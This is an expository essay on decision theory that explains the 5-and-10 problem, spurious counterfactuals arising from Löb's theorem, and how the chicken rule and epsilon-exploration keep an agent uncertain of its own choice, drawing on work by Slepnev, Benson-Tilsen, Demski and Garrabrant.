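# Must an agent stay uncertain of its own choice? The principle behind chicken rules and exploration

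## The 5-and-10 problem and two defenses against it

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among its available actions, given its beliefs and preferences. In nearly all of its methods, the agent works out what would happen if it took each action, then picks the action with the best result. Since the agent will take only one of these actions, it is also reasoning about actions that it never takes. This is usually harmless. A person who buys the cheaper of two coats can still say what the other would have cost. But an agent that can predict its own behavior may know in advance which of its suppositions are false, and several standard ways of reasoning break down when the reasoner knows that a supposition is false.

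In the 5-and-10 problem, the usual small example, an agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It should take the $10. Yet some natural ways of formalizing this agent as a reasoner produce one that proves, without any logical error, that taking the $10 would bring it nothing, and so takes the $5. Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, credits Benja Fallenstein with noticing the danger first.

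Researchers have proposed two defenses. Under the chicken rule, an agent that proves it will not take some action takes that action at once. Under epsilon-exploration, the agent takes every action with at least some small probability, epsilon, however bad the action looks. Both keep the agent self-uncertain, meaning that while it is still choosing, its beliefs rule out none of its available actions. Researchers disagree about whether an agent needs self-uncertainty to choose well, whether it is enough, and whether some other way of reasoning makes it unnecessary.

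### An agent that can read its own program

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) sets up the problem with two short programs. The universe, U, runs the agent, A, and pays out the value of the bill that A returns, so U() = 5 if A() = 5, and U() = 10 if A() = 10. The agent has the source code of both programs. (A program can contain its own source code through a technique called quining.) It spends a long but limited time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y", where x and y may be 0, 5 or 10. It takes the $5 if it finds such a proof with x greater than y, and otherwise takes the $10.

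The universe pays 5 for the $5 bill and 10 for the $10 bill, but a proof with x greater than y may still exist. This is because the "if ... then" in these sentences is the material implication of formal logic, which is true whenever its first part is false. Suppose the agent takes the $5. Then "A() = 10" is false, so "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" and "if A() = 10 then U() = 1,000,000" are both true. A statement of this kind, which holds only because the agent will not take the action, is a spurious counterfactual.

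So there is a circle, in which the agent would take the $5 if it believed that the $10 brings nothing, and the sentence stating that belief would be true if it took the $5. The circle alone doesn't prove that the agent takes the $5, because the agent might just as well be in the opposite circle, where it takes the $10. Löb's theorem, a result of mathematical logic from 1955, pushes it into the bad one. Let the agent's formal system be Peano arithmetic, or PA, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, and write □P for "PA proves P". The theorem is that if PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P. So PA proves □P → P only for those sentences that it proves anyway, although one might have expected it to do so for every P, since □P → P only expresses confidence in PA's own proofs.

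Let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". Suppose that PA proves P. Given enough time, the agent finds a proof with x greater than y and takes the $5. P is then true, because the universe pays $5 for the $5 bill, which makes the first half true, and "A() = 10" is false, which makes the second half true. So the provability of P implies P. This argument uses only the text of the two programs, and PA can carry it out, so PA proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P, so the agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

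Demski and Garrabrant stress that more thinking does not fix the error, since a longer search only makes the agent more likely to find the bad proof. They also concede that the example is slightly rigged, because the agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 by default. This asymmetry determines which of the two circles the agent ends up in.

### The derivation line by line

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) removes the default, leaving a plain proof-based agent. UDT is updateless decision theory, proposed by Wei Dai in 2009, in which an agent chooses among actions or plans by working out what follows if its own algorithm outputs each of them. For each bill in turn, Benson-Tilsen's agent searches for a proof of some sentence "if A() = this bill, then U() = u" and records the payoff u from the first such proof it finds. Once it has a payoff for each bill, it takes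 the bill with the higher payoff. Benson-Tilsen's proof that the agent takes the $5 runs as follows, with an asterisk on two steps that need special knowledge.

1. PA proves "if A() = 5, then U() = 5". The code of U shows as much.
2. PA proves that it proves this. (PA can verify any particular finite proof of its own.)
3. (*) PA proves that the agent finds the proof of "if A() = 5, then U() = 5", and so writes down 5 for the $5 bill.
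4. Suppose now that PA proves A() = 5. Formally this line is the tautology □(A() = 5) → □(A() = 5), and its only job is to open the supposition.
5. On that supposition PA also proves A() ≠ 10, since the agent takes only one bill.
6. On the same supposition PA proves "if A() = 10, then U() = 0", because an implication with a refuted first part comes for free.
7. (*) On the same supposition the agent finds the proof of "if A() = 10, then U() = 0", and so writes down 0 for the $10 bill.
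8. The agent compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5. PA has therefore proved □(A() = 5) → A() = 5.
9. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A() = 5.

PA is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, so the agent does take the $5.

The asterisks mark the steps where the argument goes from "a proof exists" to "the agent finds this proof rather than another". Under the supposition in line 4, PA proves "if A() = 10, then U() = u" for every u, including the correct value, 10. The agent writes down 0 only if it finds the proof for 0 first, and the argument works in PA only if the search order is simple enough for PA to prove that this happens. Line 3 needs a similar condition for the $5 bill. These conditions cannot always hold. If they did, the same nine lines with the bills swapped would prove A() = 10, and PA would be inconsistent.

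Benson-Tilsen proves a theorem that shows how much the order matters for agents with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a given search ever ends, and so whether a given sentence has a proof. Such an agent tests possible payoffs for each action in a fixed order and keeps the first one that PA proves. Its choice then depends only on the true payoffs and the payoff it tests first for each action. With the two bills, and ties going to the $10, the agent takes the $5 exactly when the first payoff it tests for the $10 bill is below $5 and also below the first payoff it tests for the $5 bill. An agent that starts from 5 for the $5 bill and 0 for the $10 bill therefore takes the $5. One that starts from 0 for both bills takes the $10, but only by luck, since it has recorded a spurious payoff of 0 for the $5 bill.

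Checking short proofs first protects the agent in the bare problem, but not in every variant. Demski and Garrabrant grant that such an agent takes the $10 in the bare problem, where it is very easy to prove that the $10 bill pays $10. Slepnev (2012) considers a universe that runs a long, complicated computation before it pays out the $10. A valid proof of that payout has to trace the whole computation, so it grows with the computation's length. The spurious proof can skip that part of the program, so it stays about the same length. If the computation is long enough, the spurious proof is the shorter of the two.

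The same post contains a second construction, in which the agent doesn't search for proofs but receives one from another program, checks it, and acts on it if it is valid. The other program looks for a proof of the sentence "the $5 option brings 5, and any other choice brings at most 5". If that sentence is provable, the program finds the proof, the agent accepts it and takes the $5, and this makes the sentence true. By Löb's theorem, the sentence is therefore provable, and the agent ends with $5 when it could have had $10. Slepnev concludes that valid arguments can lead such an agent to arbitrary actions. I find it hard to see how checking proofs more carefully would help, because the proof has no faulty step.

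### Conditioning on an action of probability zero

Most decision theory works with probabilities and not with proofs, and there the same trouble takes the form of a division by zero. Evidential decision theory values an action by conditioning on it: the agent adds "I take this action" to its beliefs and computes the utility it should then expect. The rule for conditional probability is

P(outcome | action) = P(outcome and action) / P(action).

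If the agent is certain that it will not take the $10, then P(A() = 10) is 0. The probability of taking the $10 and receiving any given sum is also 0, so the expected value of taking the $10 is 0/0, which is undefined. This certainty is hard to avoid in the standard theory, because an ideal Bayesian reasoner gives probability 1 to every logical truth. The output of a known deterministic program is a logical truth, so if such a reasoner knows its own source code, it also knows its own action.

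A common reply is that a real agent is never quite certain of its action, since its hardware may fail. That doubt makes the fraction well defined but not sensible. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an agent that is almost sure to take a poor action and would take the best one only if cosmic rays struck its circuits. Conditional on taking the best action, the agent has been damaged and would give up a good deal to have itself reset, so the best action looks bad because of what would have to cause it. Demski and Garrabrant add that a little doubt about the situation doesn't remove the proof-based problem either, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces the 5-and-10 problem can go through the whole spurious argument within that 95%.

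Causal decision theory, which Soares and Fallenstein describe as the academic standard, values an action by what it would cause. In its usual formal version, the agent draws a graph of causes and effects, cuts the links that lead into its own action, sets the action directly and works out the consequences. Causal and evidential decision theory disagree on Newcomb's problem, in which an agent may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a second one that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. Evidential theory, as usually applied, recommends taking only the opaque box, since doing so is strong evidence that the million is there. Causal theory recommends taking both, since the choice can no longer change what the boxes contain.

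An agent might avoid the 0/0 if we drop the assumption that it knows all logical truths. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the best-developed account of such a reasoner, called a logical inductor. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them day by day, often well before any proof is found. Its probabilities behave like market prices for shares that pay $1 if a statement is true and nothing otherwise. The defining condition is roughly that no trading strategy generated in polynomial time can make unlimited profits at limited risk.

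An agent that consults a logical inductor can still take the $5, however often it faces the choice. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, considers an agent that chooses between the two bills every day, with utility scaled so that the $10 is worth 1 and the $5 is worth 0.5. It takes whichever bill has the higher expected utility conditional on taking it. Suppose one trader begins with most of the market's wealth and spends it on conditional contracts, which are void if their condition fails. The trader holds the expected utility of the $5 near 0.5, which is correct, and that of the $10 near 0, so the agent takes the $5. The contracts on the $5 then settle at a fair price and those on the $10 are void, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same the next day. The false price is never corrected, because the agent would have to take the $10 to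 test it.

### The chicken rule

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) presented the remedy for proof-based agents. Slepnev attributes the basic idea to Vladimir Nesov and himself, and Nesov explains in the comments that he had arrived at the explicit rule that April: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity." Earlier versions of the agent searched for proofs up to a fixed length, and Slepnev objected that this limit was arbitrary. The new version instead uses a halting oracle to determine whether a formal system S, such as PA, proves a given sentence. The agent then follows three steps.

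1. If S proves A() ≠ a for some action a, return a.
2. For every action a, find a utility u such that S proves "if A() = a, then U() = u". If there is no such proof for some action, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest utility found in step 2.

Step 1 is the chicken rule, named after the phrase "playing chicken with the universe." The agent threatens to take any action that it proves it will not take.

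Slepnev uses two lemmas to show that the agent chooses well. He works them out for Newcomb's problem, and they apply unchanged to the two bills. The first lemma is that S proves "if A() = 5, then U() = 5" and "if A() = 10, then U() = 10". Both follow from the code of U alone, without examining A. The second is that S proves no other utility for either bill. Suppose S proved "if A() = 10, then U() = 0". Together with the correct implication, this would let S prove that taking the $10 bill makes U() equal to both 0 and 10, which is impossible, so S would prove A() ≠ 10. Step 1 would then make the agent return 10, and S would have proved something false. This cannot happen if S is sound, so the spurious implication has no proof. In step 2 the agent therefore finds 5 for the $5 bill and 10 for the $10 bill, and in step 3 it takes the $10.

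The same argument explains why a sound system never triggers step 1. To trigger it, S would have to prove A() ≠ a for some action a. The agent would then take an action that S had proved it would not take, so S would have proved a falsehood. The threat therefore works without the agent carrying it out. Slepnev first wrote that S would be "inconsistent" but changed the word to "unsound" after a reader objected. The argument shows only that S has proved a false sentence, whereas an inconsistent system proves both a sentence and its negation.

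The nine-line argument now fails at line 8. Lines 4 to 6 still hold, because if PA proves A() = 5, it also proves A() ≠ 10 and that the $10 brings 0. But the agent never gets to compare 5 with 0, because once it finds the proof of A() ≠ 10, it takes the $10 at step 1 (or, if PA rules out both bills, whichever one it checks first). PA therefore cannot establish that a proof of A() = 5 would lead to A() = 5, which is the premise required to apply Löb's theorem.

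An outsider who accepts that S is sound can therefore see that the agent takes the $10, but S cannot prove it. A proof of A() = 10 would yield a proof of A() ≠ 5, which would trigger step 1. S also cannot prove the second lemma, as Slepnev confirms in reply to a reader, because the lemma depends on the soundness of S, which S cannot prove. The agent is a deterministic program, so its choice is fixed, but S cannot rule out either bill. In Slepnev's original example, the same reasoning gives "if the agent takes one box, it receives $1,000,000" and "if it takes both, it receives $1,000", and the agent takes one box.

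A spurious counterfactual can set an action's value too low or too high. If the value is too low, the agent avoids the action, and the counterfactual stays true. LessWrong's *5 and 10*, a reference page on the forum where much of this work first appeared, gives an informal version in which the value is too high. The agent reasons that it will never take the $5, that anything follows from a false supposition, that taking the $5 therefore brings an arbitrarily large sum, and that it should take the $5. Doing so would make its first premise false, which cannot happen if the system it reasons in is sound.

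Benson-Tilsen builds on this asymmetry. If the agent with the known search order tests the highest possible payoff first for every action, any proof of A() ≠ a would make it record that payoff for a and then take an action that PA has ruled out. Since PA is sound, no such proof exists, and all the payoffs the agent records are correct. With this ordering, the agent doesn't need step 1 as a separate clause. Benson-Tilsen also proves that, for this simple class of agents, no other search order guarantees the best available result in every universe. The theorem does not cover agents that reason with probabilities, or agents whose search order is too complicated for PA to describe.

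The protection depends on the agent acting on its own conclusions. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of UDT that goes through outcomes from best to worst and returns the first policy that provably attains the outcome. It succeeds when it evaluates itself, for the reason just given. But it can fail when it evaluates another program, such as one that always returns "Low" and never "Medium" or "High". PA proves that this program does not choose "Medium", so it also proves that choosing "Medium" would bring the best outcome, and nothing later makes the proof false. The procedure may then recommend "Medium" although "High" is better.

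Benson-Tilsen is not entirely happy with the rule because it looks like an agent sabotaging its own self-knowledge, and he leaves open whether an agent able to rewrite its program would keep it. The rule also doesn't extend neatly to probabilities. In at least one framework for probabilities over logical theories, due to Paul Christiano and others, the obvious translation, "take at once any action that has probability 0", might only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal.

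### Epsilon-exploration

Epsilon-exploration gives every action a minimum probability that is not infinitesimal. In its plain form, the agent does this with a source of randomness. With two bills and epsilon at 1%, it can choose by a fair coin toss on 2% of occasions and take the bill with the higher expected utility on the other 98%. Each bill then has a probability of at least 1%, whatever the agent believes about it.

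For an agent that knows how the universe works, this already removes the division by zero. Suppose the agent currently favors the $5 and takes the $10 only when the coin makes it. The probability that it takes the $10 is 0.01, and the probability that it takes the $10 and receives $10 is also 0.01, so P(U() = 10 | A() = 10) = 0.01/0.01 = 1. The agent therefore values the $10 bill at $10 and switches to it. The chance of a hardware fault also made the fraction well defined, but a fault, unlike a coin toss, brings other misfortunes with it.

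Exploration also gives data to an agent that has to learn what its actions bring. Suppose the agent starts out firmly convinced that the $10 is worthless. Over 10,000 rounds, exploration still leads it to take the $10 about 100 times, and each time it receives $10. It has to revise its estimate, and from then on it takes the $10 on 99% of rounds. It still takes the $5 on the other 1%, which costs it an average of five cents a round. It can reduce this cost by exploring less as time passes, though not too quickly. If the exploration rate on round n is 1/n, the expected number of explorations grows without limit even as their share of all rounds falls toward zero. If the rate is 1/2ⁿ, the expected number over infinitely many rounds is only 1, and the agent may well stop exploring before it has learned anything.

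Demski and Garrabrant add the condition that the agent must be unable to predict when it is about to explore. If it could tell that the current round was ordinary, the probability of the disfavored action given that knowledge would again be 0. It could also treat exploratory rounds as a separate case and not apply what it learned from them to ordinary rounds.

In the comments on Slepnev's 2011 post, a reader proposed giving the agent a very small chance of acting at random. The reply was that the decision theory mailing list had already discussed this, and that it works as intended only if different copies of the agent draw *correlated* random numbers. When Newcomb's problem is written as a program, the agent runs twice, once to fix the prediction and once to make the choice. If each run draws its own random number independently, a random choice no longer matches the prediction. The 5-and-10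 problem involves no copies, so this difficulty does not arise there.

A logical inductor offers a way to explore without any coin. It relies on a sentence S_n that refers to its own probability:

S_n is true exactly when P_n(S_n) < epsilon,

where P_n(S_n) is the probability that the inductor gives to S_n on day n. The agent explores on day n if and only if S_n is true. Self-referential sentences of this type look paradoxical. If the inductor thinks S_n unlikely, S_n is true, and if it thinks S_n fairly likely, S_n is false. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor copes with them by letting the probability converge to the threshold. In market terms, a price clearly below epsilon invites traders to buy a share that is certain to pay, a price clearly above it invites them to sell a share that is certain to be worthless, and so the price settles so close to epsilon that no efficient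 trader can tell on which side it will fall.

The sentence is useful for two reasons. First, the fraction of sentences like S_n that have been true up to day n returns again and again to values arbitrarily near the threshold, so the agent keeps exploring at a rate of around epsilon. Second, no polynomial-time method can systematically predict exploration better than by giving it probability epsilon, because a trader using such a method would grow rich. The agent therefore meets Demski and Garrabrant's condition even though it is deterministic. When it explores, it can take the action it considers least likely given that it is exploring, so in the long run it takes each of the two bills with a frequency of at least about half of epsilon.

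Garrabrant's own version of 2017 does without the extra sentence and looks at the actions themselves. If P_n(A_n = 5) is below epsilon, the agent takes the $5; if P_n(A_n = 10) is below epsilon, it takes the $10; otherwise it compares expected utilities. (This is one of a graded series of rules that run from the chicken rule to exploration.)

Either way, the agent now keeps taking the $10 on occasional days, and on those days the conditional contracts are no longer void. The wealthy trader who held down the value of the $10 priced these contracts at almost 0, but they turn out to be worth 1, and the trader pays the difference every time. Its wealth is finite, so it cannot keep doing this. If each day's results become known soon enough, the expected utility of the $10 rises toward 1 while that of the $5 stays at 0.5, and the agent comes to take the $10 whenever it is not exploring. Garrabrant's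 bound for his version is that the long-run share of days on which the agent takes the $5, measured at its low points, is at most epsilon.

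## The case that both defenses enforce one requirement

With both the spurious proof and the wealthy trader, a false belief about the $10 bill survives because it keeps the agent from taking the bill. Garrabrant treats the two as one problem and describes the chicken rule as the proof-based analogue of exploration. *Musings on Exploration* (2018), a post that opposes exploration on other grounds, gives the same diagnosis. Both defenses keep open some possibility in which the agent takes the action, so the agent can condition on taking it.

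### Four rules in a row

In *Troll Bridge*, Demski connects the chicken rule to epsilon-exploration through two intermediate rules, so that each rule in the series differs only a little from the next.

- **Chicken rule for proofs:** if you prove that you will not take an action, take it at once.
- **Chicken rule for probabilities:** if an action has probability 0, take it at once.
- **Epsilon-chicken:** if an action has probability below epsilon, take it at once.
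- **Epsilon-exploration:** take each action at random with probability epsilon.

The two chicken rules trigger in exactly the same cases under two assumptions. The first is that the agent gives probability 0 to everything it has disproved, so anything that triggers the rule for proofs also triggers the rule for probabilities. The agent might still give probability 0 to an action it has not disproved, which would trigger only the rule for probabilities. The second assumption excludes this by requiring a positive probability for everything the agent has not disproved. Under both assumptions, neither rule ever triggers if the system is sound.

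The step from 0 to epsilon is a generalization, not an equivalence. The rule for probabilities exists because nobody can condition on an event of probability 0. Demski extends it because an agent has little experience of actions it hardly ever takes, so its conditional beliefs about them are probably bad too. *Musings on Exploration* supports this with a theorem about the best estimates available to a reasoner with limited computing time. Errors in such estimates grow when the reasoner divides by the probability of the condition. On this account, conditional estimates become unreliable well before that probability reaches 0, where they are undefined. Suppose the agent's estimate of P(U() = 10 and A() = 10) is off by 0.0001. If it takes the $10 bill half the time, its estimate of P(U() = 10 | A() = 10) is off by 0.0002. If it takes the bill 1% of the time, the error is 0.01. At 0.01%, the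 error is 1, which makes the estimate worthless.

A comment under the same post gives a reason to doubt that the analogy will last. The spurious proof relies on Löb's theorem, which fails if "PA proves P" is replaced with "P has probability at least 0.95". Proofs of P and "if P then Q" together give a proof of Q, but if each statement only has probability 0.95, Q may have a probability of only 0.90, and the probability can fall further with each step of a long argument. An agent that is merely confident of its action may therefore avoid the problem faced by an agent that has a proof. The commenter still considers the rules closely analogous as far as anyone currently understands them, and I think that is fair, since the division problem in the last paragraph doesn't depend on Löb's theorem.

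Epsilon-chicken and epsilon-exploration differ in where the randomness comes from. Garrabrant's 2017 rule, a case of epsilon-chicken, uses the agent's own probabilities instead of a coin. An observer with enough computing power could work out those probabilities and know the agent's choice in advance, whereas no one can predict a real coin.

Demski and Garrabrant's condition that the agent must not foresee its exploration suggests that exploration depends on what the agent believes about itself, not only on what it tries. *Predictable Exploration* (2017) raises the same problem of foreseeable exploration for a pseudorandom source that the agent's own logical inductor can easily predict. If the agent took the $5 on every hundredth day and the $10 on all others, it would take both bills with a fixed frequency and still know each day which one it was about to take. A fixed frequency is therefore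 not enough. The agent must also be unable to rule the action out at the moment of choice, and the chicken rule enforces this.

### How much uncertainty each rule secures

The common requirement comes in three strengths.

1. The agent has disproved no action: for every available action a, its formal system does not prove A() ≠ a.
2. Every action has positive probability: P(A() = a) > 0 for every a.
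3. Every action has probability at least epsilon: P(A() = a) ≥ epsilon for every a, with the same epsilon on every occasion.

An action with a probability of at least epsilon has a positive probability, and if the agent's beliefs respect proofs, an action with a positive probability has no disproof. Conversely, an action that the agent has not disproved gets a positive probability only under Demski's extra assumption. Positive probabilities can also shrink toward zero over a series of choices, as with an exploration rate of 1/2ⁿ, so that no single positive epsilon is a lower bound for all of them.

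The chicken rule for proofs secures the weakest form, provided that the formal system is sound. In the comments on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Nesov explains that the system S then contains a consistent theory of what each action would lead to. One can add either "A() = 5" or "A() = 10" to S without contradiction.

Every consistent theory has a model, a structure in which all its statements hold. So there is a model in which Slepnev's agent takes the $5, although in reality it takes the $10. The agent's program returns the $5 only at step 1, so in this model S proves A() ≠ 5 and the agent takes the $5 anyway. *Musings on Exploration* describes a similar effect, which it calls an implicit exploration step, in proof-based agents that have no explicit chicken rule. In a model where such an agent has a proof that it won't take some action, it can also prove that the action brings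 an arbitrarily good outcome, so it takes it. I find this the most persuasive link between the two defenses, because the proof-based agent does explore, but only in models that don't describe the real world.

The chicken rule for probabilities guarantees that each action has a positive probability, so the expectation conditional on it is defined, although in Christiano's framework the probability may be only infinitesimal. Epsilon-exploration guarantees a probability of at least epsilon on each occasion, if the agent knows its own program and can't predict the coin. Epsilon-chicken doesn't quite guarantee this, because the action's probability is below epsilon whenever the rule triggers. But an accurate reasoner can't leave the probability clearly below epsilon day after day, since the agent would then take the action every day.

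Even the weakest form needs a time limit if the agent is an ordinary program without a halting oracle. PA can prove the output of any program that halts by tracing its run, so PA eventually disproves every action but one. Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, points out that such an agent only has to avoid predicting its decision before making it. In his version of the rule, the agent runs the proof search for a limited number of steps, M, and acts against any prediction of its action that the search finds.

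The limit of M steps has to be long enough to catch spurious proofs. Let L be the length of the correct proofs about the two bills, and suppose the agent finds a spurious proof of about the same length that the $10 bill brings nothing. Combining it with the correct proof for that bill gives a disproof of A() = 10 that is only slightly longer than 2L. If M steps are enough to reach proofs of that length, the disproof triggers the rule, which cannot happen in a sound system. So the agent never finds the spurious proof. A reader objected that M is part of the agent's program, so raising M might also raise L. Nesov conceded this and said the argument needs a bound on L that still holds after M is raised.

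### A search order that plays chicken

The best evidence that an agent needs such a rule comes from Benson-Tilsen. Similarity among the rules doesn't show that any of them is needed, but Benson-Tilsen describes an agent with a halting oracle and no explicit chicken rule. For each action, the agent goes down a fixed list of possible payoffs and records the first one that PA proves.

The recorded payoff is always either the true one or the first on the list. An assumption about the universe guarantees that PA proves the true payoff. If the agent stops at a false payoff before reaching the true one, PA proves two different payoffs for the same action, so it also proves that the agent does not take that action. PA then proves every payoff for that action, so the agent must have stopped at the first on the list.

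This makes it possible to say exactly when a spurious proof determines the agent's choice. Benson-Tilsen says that one action dominates another if its true payoff and the first payoff on its list are both higher than the first payoff on the other action's list. Suppose the right of two envelopes dominates the left. If PA proves that the agent won't take the left envelope, the agent records the first payoff on that envelope's list. For the right envelope it records either the true payoff or the first on the list, and both are higher, so it takes the right. So if PA proves that the agent won't take the left envelope, the agent doesn't take it, and by Löb's theorem PA does prove this.

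An action is *safe* if it dominates every action with a higher true payoff and no action with a lower true payoff dominates it. Benson-Tilsen proved that there is always exactly one safe action and that the agent takes it. In other words, the better of any two actions wins unless the worse one dominates it, and the agent takes the action that wins all its comparisons. An observer who knows the true payoffs and the first entry on each list can find this action in a single pass through the actions, without searching for proofs.

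Suppose payoffs can be any whole number of dollars, and the agent tests $8 first for the left envelope and $20 first for the right. The table compares this agent with one that starts both lists with a symbol it treats as larger than any number.

| Left pays | Right pays | Lists start with $8 and $20 | Both lists start with the symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $5 | takes left, gets $10 | takes left, gets $10 |
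| $10 | $9 | takes right, gets $9 | takes left, gets $10 |
| $1,000,000 | $9 | takes right, gets $9 | takes left, gets $1,000,000 |

In the top row, the right envelope's true payoff is $5, less than $8, so it doesn't dominate the left one and the agent chooses correctly. When the right envelope pays $9, it beats the $8 on both counts, so the agent never takes the left envelope, whatever is in it.

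Benson-Tilsen's Corollary 4.6 generalizes the bottom row. If some possible payoff is higher than the one that starts the lowest-starting list, another action may bring that higher payoff and so dominate the action with that list. The agent will then pass up the dominated action, however much it is worth. The only search order that guarantees the best action is therefore the one that plays chicken by beginning every list with the highest possible payoff, or with the symbol if there is no highest.

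The proof assumes that the neglected action can bring more than its rival, which is always possible when payoffs have no upper limit. When they do have one, the corollary is missing a small exception, because the action that wins ties may start from the second-highest payoff. For example, if the only possible payoffs are $0 and $10 and ties go to the left envelope, an agent that tests $0 first for the left and $10 first for the right still gets the best available sum in every case. The exception doesn't affect the main point, but it makes Benson-Tilsen's phrase "the only way to win" slightly too strong.

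The theorem assumes that the agent has a halting oracle, so it finds any proof that exists, and that it knows its own search order, which is simple enough for PA to reason about. It also assumes that the universe is *transparent*, so that PA can prove what each action actually yields, and that payoffs depend only on which action the agent takes, not on how it chose. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a universe that lowers an agent's payoff for acting on a chicken rule.

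An agent can also choose well without being self-uncertain. One that tests 0 first for both bills takes the $10 even though PA has disproved that it takes the $5. The corollary concerns a guarantee that holds across all universes of this type, whatever the true payoffs, and it covers only agents that reason from their own action. Benson-Tilsen notes that in these universes the agent could instead get correct values by looking for proofs about arbitrary programs, of the form "if this program takes action a, then the universe pays it u". He avoids this shortcut because he wants to understand agents that can recognize copies of themselves by deduction. He claims only "some small evidence" that an agent that knows all logical truths may have to limit its self-knowledge, which seems about right to me.

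### Cutting the links between agent and world

A comment under *Predictable Exploration* suggests that the chicken rule and exploration might both serve to cut every logical link they can between an agent's action and its computations. An agent forms such a link when it bases its action on the result of a computation, and cuts it when it acts so as to make the result false or improbable. On this reading, once the agent has cut the links it can, it treats any fact about the world that is still correlated with its action as an effect of that action.

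Nesov had a similar idea in 2012. He starts from the halting problem. No program can predict, for every program, whether it halts, because a program could run the predictor on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicts. An agent following the chicken rule does the same with its own predictions about its action. In the comments, Nesov suggests that controlling an event may mean making it unpredictable outright but predictable given one's own action. Slepnev's agent controls its payoff in this sense. Before the agent chooses, S proves neither that it will receive $10 nor that it won't, but S does prove that it will receive $10 if it takes the $10 bill. The agent has no control over whether 2 + 2 = 4, which S proves outright, or over a coin toss on another planet, which stays unpredictable even given the action. An agent that has already proved A() = 5 can predict its payoff outright,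 so by this definition it has lost control of the payoff.

Exploration cuts the links between a choice and what would normally influence it, as a randomized trial does. *Musings on Exploration* also draws this comparison. Patients who choose a drug for themselves may be sicker than those who don't, so a difference in recovery may have nothing to do with the drug. If a coin decides who gets it, health no longer influences the choice, and a difference in recovery is much better evidence of the drug's effect. Soares and Fallenstein's cosmic-ray example has the same flaw as the comparison of patients who choose for themselves.

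Causal decision theory also cuts links, but from outside, in a graph of causes and effects. Nesov compares the chicken rule to a similar operation that replaces the agent in the description of the universe with an equivalent program that S cannot analyze. That operation would require finding every copy of the agent first, which would already solve most of the problem. An agent that follows the chicken rule makes itself opaque to S, and its exact copies do the same because they run the same rule, so nobody has to find them.

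The chicken rule, however, only keeps the agent's own formal system from proving what the agent will choose. Exact copies still make the same choice, which is why Slepnev's agent can take one box in Newcomb's problem and expect the million to be there. If the copies explore using separate private coins, their choices can differ. So this reading explains what the defenses have in common, but it also suggests that exploration isn't just a stronger version of the chicken rule.

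The agent would do better to keep some of the lost links. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A player may want its partner to have a short, simple argument that predicts its cooperation, and the commenter counts such arguments among the links that the two defenses cut. Nesov is more hopeful, because the agent only needs "I cooperate" to be unprovable while it deliberates, and "if I cooperate, the other player cooperates" can remain provable. In matching pennies, where one player wins by guessing the other's move, a player does want to cut whatever makes its move predictable. The commenter would therefore prefer an agent that chooses which links to form and which to cut. But such an agent would have to know what each pattern of links would lead to, and the commenter sees no obvious way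 for it to find out without acting unpredictably, which cuts the links again.

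## The case that they meet two different needs

Demski's four rules form a gradual series from the chicken rule to exploration, but *Troll Bridge* also gives the two ends of the series different purposes. The chicken rule ensures that, for each action, the agent's beliefs have a model in which it takes that action, so that it can reason logically about every alternative. Exploration ensures that the agent has actually taken each action, so that it can estimate the consequences from experience. If an agent can meet either condition without the other, then self-uncertainty, which concerns only what the agent believes before it chooses, may be the whole point of the chicken rule and little more than a side effect of exploration.

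### Experience without self-uncertainty

Suppose an agent chooses between the two bills every day. Every hundredth day it takes the $10 regardless of how much it values it, and on all other days it takes the bill it values more. It knows this schedule, and it starts out convinced that the $10 is worthless. On day 100 it takes the $10 and receives $10. It has gained experience of that action even though it was certain beforehand that it would take it.

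Whether this experience helps depends on how the agent forms its estimates. One kind of agent keeps a running average of what each bill has paid. After day 100, its average is $10 for one bill and $5 for the other, so from day 101 it takes the $10. This agent never calculates the probability of its own action, so it never divides by that probability.

*Troll Bridge* points out that a typical reinforcement learner, a program that learns from rewards which actions to repeat, does no logical reasoning about itself and therefore needs no chicken rule. But it still has to explore. If the learner in the example didn't explore every hundredth day, it would take the $5 forever and never find out that its first estimate was wrong.

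The exploration doesn't have to be random either. *Musings on Exploration* mentions a method in which a learning agent's estimates for actions it hasn't yet taken are deliberately set too high. Suppose the agent starts with an estimate of $20 for both bills, and ties go to the $5. On the first day it takes the $5 and lowers that estimate to $5. On the second day it takes the $10, which now has the higher estimate, and lowers that estimate to $10. From then on it always takes the $10. Anyone who has read the program can predict each of these choices.

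Benson-Tilsen's safe search order also starts every action at the highest possible payoff, but the proof-based agent never acts on an inflated payoff. The learner finds out an action's true payoff by acting on the inflated one.

*Predictable Exploration* explains why the same schedule fails an agent that values actions by conditioning. If this agent is certain on day 101 that it will take the $5, the value of the $10 is again 0/0, whatever happened on day 100. In a logical inductor, a rich trader could price the $10 correctly on every hundredth day and at 0 on all other days. Its contracts for the hundredth days would settle at a fair price and the rest would be void, so it would lose nothing. This agent has enough experience and lacks only uncertainty about its own choice.

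### Self-uncertainty without experience

The opposite failure occurs when the agent rules out neither bill but rarely takes one of them, so it divides by a small probability. For the $10 bill, it divides the payoff it expects from the bill, counting as zero the cases where it doesn't take the bill, by the probability that it takes the bill. The table shows what happens if that expected payoff is one cent too low.

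| Probability of taking the $10 | Correct top of the ratio | Top with the error | Estimated value of the $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $5.00 | $4.99 | $9.98 |
| 0.01 | $0.10 | $0.09 | $9.00 |
| 0.002 | $0.02 | $0.01 | $5.00 |
| 0.001 | $0.01 | $0.00 | $0.00 |

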